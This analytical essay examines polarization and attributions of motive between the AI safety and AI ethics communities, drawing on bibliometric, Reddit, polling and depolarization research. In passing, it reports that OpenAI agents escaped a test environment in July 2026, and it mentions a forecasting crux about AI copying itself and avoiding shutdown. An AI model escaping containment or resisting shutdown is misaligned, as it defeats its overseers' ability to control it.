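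The homophily calculation seems to have counted each of these mixed authors as either safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but that can't be right. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would make at least one of them mixed under this scoring, so any link between the fields must involve a mixed author.

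The figures for each field point the same way. Of safety authors' links, 73.5% stayed within safety, and of ethics authors' links, 68.2% stayed within ethics. For every 100 links between the fields, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and

(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%,

which leaves no room for a third, mixed group. The 83.1% therefore describes people who lean towards one field, many of whom have also worked on the other's subjects.

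The figure is probably inflated too, because co-authors' labels are based partly on the paper they wrote together. For someone with two papers, the shared paper accounts for about half the label, so co-authors would often match even if they had chosen each other without regard to field. Neither null model corrects for this, since both break the connection between a shared paper and a shared label. A fairer test would label each author by the papers they wrote without that co-author.

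Roytburg and Miller also report that a few people connect the two fields. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that the 5% of authors with the most links lay on 88.1% of them. (In their abstract they refer to 5% of papers, but they analyzed authors.) When they shuffled the field labels, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains, which suggests that a few prolific people connect most of this network, whichever field they belong to.

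In another of their results, ethics researchers look scattered rather than closed off. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, fewer than the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within the same distance, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be that close to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

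Co-authorship can't show whether the fields dislike each other, because people write papers with whoever works nearby, shares their funding or attends the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller suggest that two complaints keep the fields apart. One is the distraction claim, and the other is that engineers find calls for "justice" too vague to build into a system. People do make both complaints, but nobody has tested whether they affect whom people choose as co-authors.

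### What researchers write about the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the text of 3,555 papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). The 1,775 AI ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 research labs and individual researchers, and some had not been peer reviewed.

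A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions. It is 1 if the other field never comes up, 2 if it gets a passing mention, 3 if the paper takes up its positions, and 4 if those are the paper's main topic. The integration score measures how far the paper combines the concerns of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 and 4 as high, which gave them four "modes" of engagement:

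| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers and radical confrontation for only 32. A paper that mentioned the other field in passing still counted as disengaged, so the share that never mentioned it was lower, at about 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers.

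Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage with the tensions between the fields, but a low score can't show that anyone refused. Someone writing about how to make a model forget private data, or how to measure bias in a hiring tool, usually has no reason to bring up the other field. Calling the silence deliberate attributes a motive to thousands of people without evidence of what any of them intended.

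The scores are also rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in the three rarer modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

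They drew the other 100 papers they checked at random from the more than 3,300 that the model had classed as disengaged. If the model had misclassified just 2% of all the papers in that group, that would be about 67 papers, twice as many as it classed as confrontational.

Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. This gives some support to safety advocates who say most of the hostility comes from the ethics side. But even among ethics papers that mentioned AI safety, only 5.5% were confrontational, compared with 0.9% of safety papers that mentioned AI ethics. Safety researchers also do much of their arguing on forums such as LessWrong, which the study did not cover.

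A paper can be confrontational in this sense without attacking anyone's motives. One example is the argument that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, which is a claim about AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention cruder attacks, such as accusing the founders of AI safety of "malign intent" or dismissing ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers", but they did not count these separately. The number of papers that attack motives could therefore be well below 32.

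Flat rejection was rare even in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded 1,254 stances that these papers took on particular risks and remedies. It classed 71% as endorsements, 26% as acceptance with conditions, and 1.4% as opposition. Many of the endorsements were presumably of concerns from the paper's own field, and nobody independently checked the model's coding.

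The two fields sometimes reach the same conclusion separately. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a test meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence may detect only whether it contains "not".

### Abuse on Reddit

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 Reddit posts written between November 2022 and June 2026. Of the 25 communities they drew from, 15 opposed AI, four supported it, two were for debating it and four were for general discussion of it. After removing deleted and very short posts, they used GPT-5.4-mini to label the remaining 336,000 or so. A post counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to make someone leave the discussion. On a sample of 766 posts, the model's labels agreed fairly well with those of human readers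 (a kappa of 0.72).

| Type of community | Toxic posts | Main targets, as a share of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 35.6% | Anti-AI people, 67.2% |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% | Pro-AI people, 46.5% |
| Mixed | 24.7% | Each side about equally, 39.0% and 41.2% |
| General | 4.4% | AI systems and companies, 67.5% |

Across the 21 communities devoted to the dispute over AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, almost seven times the rate in the general communities. The pro-AI communities had a higher rate than the anti-AI ones, but communities on the same side varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

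The comparison with general communities has limits. People who join a group set up for conflict are likely to be looking for it, and Zhang and colleagues did not match the two kinds of community by size, subject or strictness of moderation. The study left out posts that moderators had removed, so a strictly moderated community looks politer than its members are. It also labelled only posts, not the comments below them, where much of the arguing on Reddit takes place.

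This fight is largely about AI-generated art and companies scraping people's work from the internet to train AI. One community, DefendingAIArt, supplied 94% of the pro-AI posts that Zhang and colleagues labelled. Two of the three largest anti-AI communities were ArtistHate and Ai_art_is_not_art. Across the 21 communities, a third of the posts about taking action against AI discussed tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, which subtly alter images to protect them from use in training. AIDangers, the community whose name comes closest to the concerns of AI safety, supplied about 2% of the posts.

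Many of these people probably belong to none of the camps in the policy debate. An illustrator who objects to scraping shares AI ethics researchers' concern about labour and consent, but may never have heard of those researchers. Someone who enjoys making pictures with AI doesn't necessarily want weaker laws.

Toxicity is also different from motive attribution. One toxic post called AI's opponents "clueless fools", which insults their intelligence but alleges no motive. The statement "they believe their warnings, but owning shares makes that easier" attributes a motive but would probably not count as toxic. Zhang and colleagues recorded the target of each toxic post but not the accusation.

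The number of posts has grown much faster than the share that is toxic. The 21 communities had 124 usable posts in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026. The toxic share rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and has been fairly stable since. The number of posts more than doubled in March 2025, when OpenAI released an image generator and people used it to imitate the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, but the toxic share hardly changed.

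Most of the people posting were not abusive. Of the 175,246 authors across all 25 communities, 11.4% wrote at least one toxic post.

### How silence and abuse can coexist

Researchers can be polite in their papers and hostile elsewhere, so silence in print can't show that the fields think well of each other. Reviewers would probably object to a personal attack in a paper, and the biochemists Gilbert and Mulkay studied voiced their suspicions about rivals in conversation but not in print. An ethics researcher could publish ten papers without mentioning AI safety while regularly attacking it on social media.

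The Reddit study can't fill this gap, because it covered different people in a mostly different dispute. Rating a random sample of posts from each camp would come closer, provided the raters recorded claims about motive separately from rudeness.

Hostility also attracts disproportionate attention. The general communities had four times as many usable posts as the communities set up for arguing. For each of the 26 confrontational ethics papers, about 50 others never mentioned AI safety.

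### Whether the American public divides by party

If Democrats and Republicans took opposite sides on AI, voters could extend their existing suspicions of each other to the issue. So far, the parties' supporters differ more over whom to trust than over whether to worry about AI.

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say that AI's growing role in daily life made them more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that the gap had closed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt this way. A year later, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

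The parties do differ over speed. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll followed Jacob Coxon's resignation and the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism, which may have pushed the parties apart. But its question differed from Pew's, so we can't tell from the two polls whether opinions changed.

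About eight in ten adults in the September poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

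Concern about China may divide people who agree that AI is dangerous. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes more results from the Politico poll in which most Americans saw a risk of AI destroying humanity. Respondents were split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep America's lead. A Democrat might think such a voter doesn't care about extinction, and the voter might think the Democrat doesn't care about China, when both are weighing the same two risks.

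The clearest change is in trust. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, compared Pew surveys from 2024 and February 2026, counting independents with the party they leaned towards:

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
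| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging whoever was running the government. The new gap over companies may have a similar cause, since AI executives have appeared beside Trump and his administration has favoured deregulation. The Washington Times (2026) reported the same gap in a separate survey of corporate reputations. Of the attitudes these polls measure, confidence in companies is the closest to a judgement of motive, though a person can think a company means well and still expect it to be careless.

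Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant lead. In the poll Labow describes, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. According to Ortutay and Sanders, only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better than the other.

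## What has been tried to correct false assumptions

Researchers have tested dozens of ways to correct what Democrats and Republicans wrongly believe about each other. People in the AI debate have tried fewer, mainly long structured arguments and joint articles. Several of these methods help people understand their opponents better, but there is much less evidence that they produce lasting goodwill.

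### Telling people what the other side thinks

One method is to have people guess what their opponents think and then show them the real figures. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, tested this on beliefs about political violence. Democrats and Republicans guessed that the other party's support for violence was about 3.5 to 5.5 times its true level. Some participants then saw the true figure next to their own guess. The correction reduced their own support for violence by 34%, and in another experiment it reduced their willingness to take part in violence by 44%. An effect remained about a month later.

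The correction worked best on the people who had been most wrong. But according to the Polarization Research Lab's summary of the work by Mernyk and colleagues, it did not reduce participants' dislike of the other party. A similar correction might persuade a safety researcher that few accelerationists would accept human extinction, but leave the researcher's dislike of accelerationists unchanged. It would also require knowing how many accelerationists would accept extinction, and no survey has measured that.

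Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, compared many methods at once. They invited academics and campaigners to propose treatments, received 252, and tested 25 of them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. Each person went through one treatment online, and 23 of the 25 reduced hostility to the other party. The average reduction was 5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as hostility had risen in eight years. Some treatments did much better than others:

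| What participants did | Change in hostility (points) |
|---|---|
| Watched pairs of British people bond despite political disagreements | −10.5 |
| Read that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of conflict | −10.2 |
| Read that both sides share the same moral foundations but apply them differently | −5.1 |
| Learned how far the parties' supporters agree on eight policies | −3.4 |
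| Read that opponents' views come from personal experiences of suffering | −2.1 |
| Imagined what they would believe if they had been born into different circumstances | −1.8 |

Explaining the reasons for opponents' beliefs did very little to correct false ideas about their motives. Showing likeable people from both sides worked much better.

In one treatment about motives, participants guessed how willing members of the other party were to accept terrible events, such as large numbers of COVID-19 deaths, to improve their party's chances of winning the next election. They then learned that the average member would not accept this. The treatment reduced hostility but increased participants' support for undemocratic practices by their own party. Three other treatments also increased this support, apparently among different political groups, and Voelkel and colleagues found no single cause.

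Two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 of the participants again. They rechecked ten of the treatments that had reduced hostility, and six still had a significant effect. On average, about a third of the original reduction remained. They also rechecked reductions in support for violence or undemocratic practices, and only one in ten lasted.

Others doubt that corrections work reliably even at first. In *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) surveyed 9,810 people repeatedly and found that their beliefs about the other party changed a great deal from one survey to the next. For many people, these changes would probably outweigh any correction within a month. In new experiments with 2,846 people, changing participants' beliefs about their opponents had no consistent effect on hostility.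 According to a press summary, *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization* (2024), participants even believed false statistics that made the other party look worse, but became no more hostile. Perhaps people often dislike their opponents first and then form beliefs that fit the dislike.

*Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) found that corrections had no effect when participants also received competing information. In the AI debate, someone who learns that most ethics researchers are civil about AI safety will probably see a screenshot of an insult within a day.

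Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood combined the results of 77 treatments in *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025). The average treatment reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, they call genuine dialogue the most effective tool, though it is slow and hard to provide for many people. Dialogue is more practical in the AI debate, because a few hundred researchers, executives and campaigners do most of the public arguing and many of them could meet.

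### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together under rules that encourage them to describe each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one on AI risk that the Forecasting Research Institute organised in April and May 2023.

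The institute recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other specialists, whom it expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views. They then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative.

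The participants gave these forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The project defined a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which people survive under AI control would not count.

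The medians moved slightly closer together, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Those three would probably have lowered their forecasts even without the project.

The search for cruxes was also disappointing. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap by only 1.2 points.

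One of the report's examples helps to explain why. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some alarming event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the sceptic's forecast will rise to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the forecast will fall to 0.41%. These figures have to average out to the present forecast:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

By the project's measures this question is fairly informative, yet even the alarming answer leaves the sceptic's forecast far below 20%. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. This resembles what the METR question was about, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people for new forecasts.

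Participants learned more about each other than their forecasts suggest. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, which counts against the idea that sceptics simply haven't understood the case for worry. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

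The sceptics also cared about the danger. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general assumptions about the world. The sceptics started by observing that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, though it could also be conformity.

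Open Philanthropy funded the project and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants, as the report discloses at the start. That is a reason to look for bias in the result, but a funder worried about AI is unlikely to have wanted to find that eight weeks of its side's arguments did not change the sceptics' minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* can't show whether hostile campaigners would come to trust each other, because the institute chose participants partly for their willingness to collaborate and none of the published forecasts concerned anybody's motives. Some readers attributed the stalemate between the two sides to motives. One suggested that AI safety researchers are probably biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters had little to lose by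 admitting a mistake. Another reader explained it without alleging a motive, arguing that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to give a longer argument than someone who points out that nothing like it has happened before.

### What opponents could sign together

In April 2025, two groups published influential and very different forecasts. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and then far surpasses human ability. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread gradually, like electricity or the internet.

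At a two-day workshop that July, members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a list of shared views, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented them. They published the result in Asterisk in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

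The article has 11 points of agreement. Several are about policy:

- Companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test the most advanced systems.
- Whistleblowers need stronger protection.
- Governments need more technical experts of their own.
- Present-day AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- It would be dangerous for a company to improve its AI very rapidly in secret.

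They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably follow human values, and that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.

Narayanan, Kapoor and the three *AI 2027* forecasters defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Their most useful agreement was that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. This narrowed the dispute to whether and when strong AGI will arrive. The forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon, and thought people would still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also expected a shortage of real-world data and experience to slow AI progress even if AI could do its own research.

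Opponents can agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. All five expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but the mathematical results of 2026 already make that forecast look too cautious.

Narayanan's part in the article is encouraging. In 2023 he accused people of using long-term concerns to distract from present harms, but two years later he signed a joint list with some of the best-known people who hold those concerns. He didn't need to withdraw the accusation, since the article is about AI and policy and doesn't discuss motives. Nobody has measured whether the article changed what readers think of either group. In the megastudy, showing people how much the two parties agree on policy reduced hostility by only 3 or 4 points.

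### Passing for an opponent

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter check on whether people understand their opponents. In his "ideological Turing test", someone tries to state an opponent's view so convincingly that judges can't tell them from a person who holds it. The name comes from Alan Turing's proposed test of whether a computer could pass for a person in conversation.

A version for AI could have a safety researcher and an accelerationist each answer the question "Should governments slow AI down?" as an accelerationist would. Accelerationist judges then read the two answers without names and pick the impostor. If the imitation is perfect, the judges can only guess, and about half will be right. If 15 out of 20 judges pick correctly, the imitation has probably failed, because 20 people guessing at random would do that well only about 2% of the time. The two writers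 then swap roles.

The forecasting project gave its participants an easier task, since everyone on a video call knew which side the other person was on. Even so, a reader of the institute's post noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out an important point. The concerned group's own summary began with the point that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and some of them seem unlikely. A judge from that group might well have spotted the difference.

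In a guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that "it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another".

Caplan's test measures how well people know an opponent's argument, so someone can pass it and still think the opponent is lying. Researchers could test assumptions about motives by asking people to explain why a typical opponent holds the view, in words that the opponent would accept. Failing might show confident accusers that they have misjudged the other side. Waytz and colleagues came close to such a test when they paid Democrats and Republicans to predict how the other party would describe its own motives, and the predictions improved.

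### Agreeing on a law for different reasons

Camps can also cooperate without understanding each other well. In their 2021 paper, Stix and Maas recommended what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons and leave the deeper dispute unresolved. Independent audits of AI systems are a good candidate for such an agreement. A safety researcher may want audits to catch a model that deceives its developers, and an ethics researcher may want them to catch one that discriminates against job applicants.

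This approach suits the disputes about values that Koçak and colleagues found in arguments over jobs and AI companions. They point out that more information is unlikely to settle such disputes, but bargaining may.

An agreement of this kind can break down over details. If an auditor has time for only one set of tests, the two researchers will want different ones. The agreement also looks like a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists, in which one group supports a rule on moral grounds and the other profits from it. A suspicious outsider can't tell whether it is one without knowing who gains.

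Disclosing funding would help correct false assumptions about motives. Public First Action and Build American AI, which are on opposite sides of the 2026 elections, could both name their donors without waiting for a law. Donor lists wouldn't show whether either group is sincere, though.

### Whether accusations make AI more dangerous

The LessWrong post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that hostile talk about other people's motives adds to the danger from AI. Two groups who are repeatedly told they are enemies become more likely to act as enemies, and enemies put less effort into finding an arrangement that suits them both. If they also control powerful AI, they may use it against each other.

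The poster objects to spreading the belief that the other side wants to destroy you, even when the speaker sincerely believes it. The poster doesn't object to conflict itself, since people in conflict can still look for a solution. A prominent social media post can do a lot of harm, while a private remark to an uninvolved colleague does little. The main example is a tweet in which Eliezer Yudkowsky warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the heads of AI companies would, given the chance, throw him away "like used toilet paper". The poster doubts that they would, and was struck that none of the most prominent replies asked whether it was wise to set military leaders against AI developers.

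The first step of this argument has some support. In the survey of Israelis by Waytz and colleagues, people who saw more hatred in their opponents were less willing to negotiate, though the correlation was modest. The later steps are speculative, and the poster admits it is hard to judge how much enmity any one statement creates.

Several readers objected. One pointed out that enmity can be one-sided, and that a group may be worse off if nobody warns it that another group already treats it as an enemy. Another argued that people need to know about real hostility to plan. Governments hold summits on the assumption that the heads of AI companies can work together, and this reader thought the relationship between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman was too bad for that. A third compared people who build superintelligence to a mad scientist who experiments on people without their consent, and said no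 compromise with them was possible.

The best reply in the discussion was that people can condemn an action without judging the person's character. Someone can say "what you are building may kill everyone, and you must stop" without adding that the builder is evil. Calling the builder evil may lead them to give up on seeming decent and discourage others from trying to persuade the builder. Another reader worried that AI researchers who are called evil for estimating a risk differently will stop listening.

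### When suspicion is justified

Some accusations about motives are true, so a general rule of assuming good faith would protect people who act in bad faith. Tobacco companies disputed for decades that smoking causes cancer, although their own scientists had told them it did. Critics who accused the companies of protecting their profits were right.

Such a rule also favours whoever holds the documents, because an AI company can read its own emails while a critic usually has to infer the company's motives from outside. If critics must stay silent until they have proof, the most secretive organisations will face the fewest accusations. People in power can also use a call for civility to draw attention away from what they did and towards how someone complained about it.

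But bad faith is not rare enough to ignore or common enough to assume, and people are poor at telling when they have found it. A reasonable standard should therefore let accusers speak before they have proof, provided they say how strong their evidence is. The research on how these judgements go wrong suggests six questions for anyone about to make one:

1. **Whom exactly am I accusing, and of what?** A named person or organisation can answer a specific charge. "Doomers" or "the industry" can't.
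2. **Am I saying that they gain, that they don't believe what they say, or that they are wrong?**
3. **Could I give their reasons in words they would accept?** If not, I may have overlooked an honest explanation.
4. **Would I expect to see something different if they were sincere?** Evidence that fits both explanations equally well supports neither.
5. **Would I accept the same evidence against someone on my own side?**
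6. **What would make me withdraw the accusation?** An accuser who can't name anything should present it as a suspicion.

Some critics charge that OpenAI called for regulation in public while lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act because strict rules would have been expensive. Reporters documented the lobbying, but the motive is less certain, since OpenAI may have sincerely thought that the EU was regulating the wrong thing. The company's later opposition to California's SB 1047 makes cost a more likely explanation, though someone who thought both laws were badly designed would also have opposed both. A careful critic could state the lobbying as a fact and the motive as probable, and could offer to reconsider if OpenAI supported a strict law that cost it more than its rivals.

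The charge that Jacob Coxon's resignation was a "psy op" fails the first question because Musk did not say who had run it. The narrower claim that allies knew about the resignation in advance is much easier to check, because Coxon's publicist, if he had one, could confirm or deny it.
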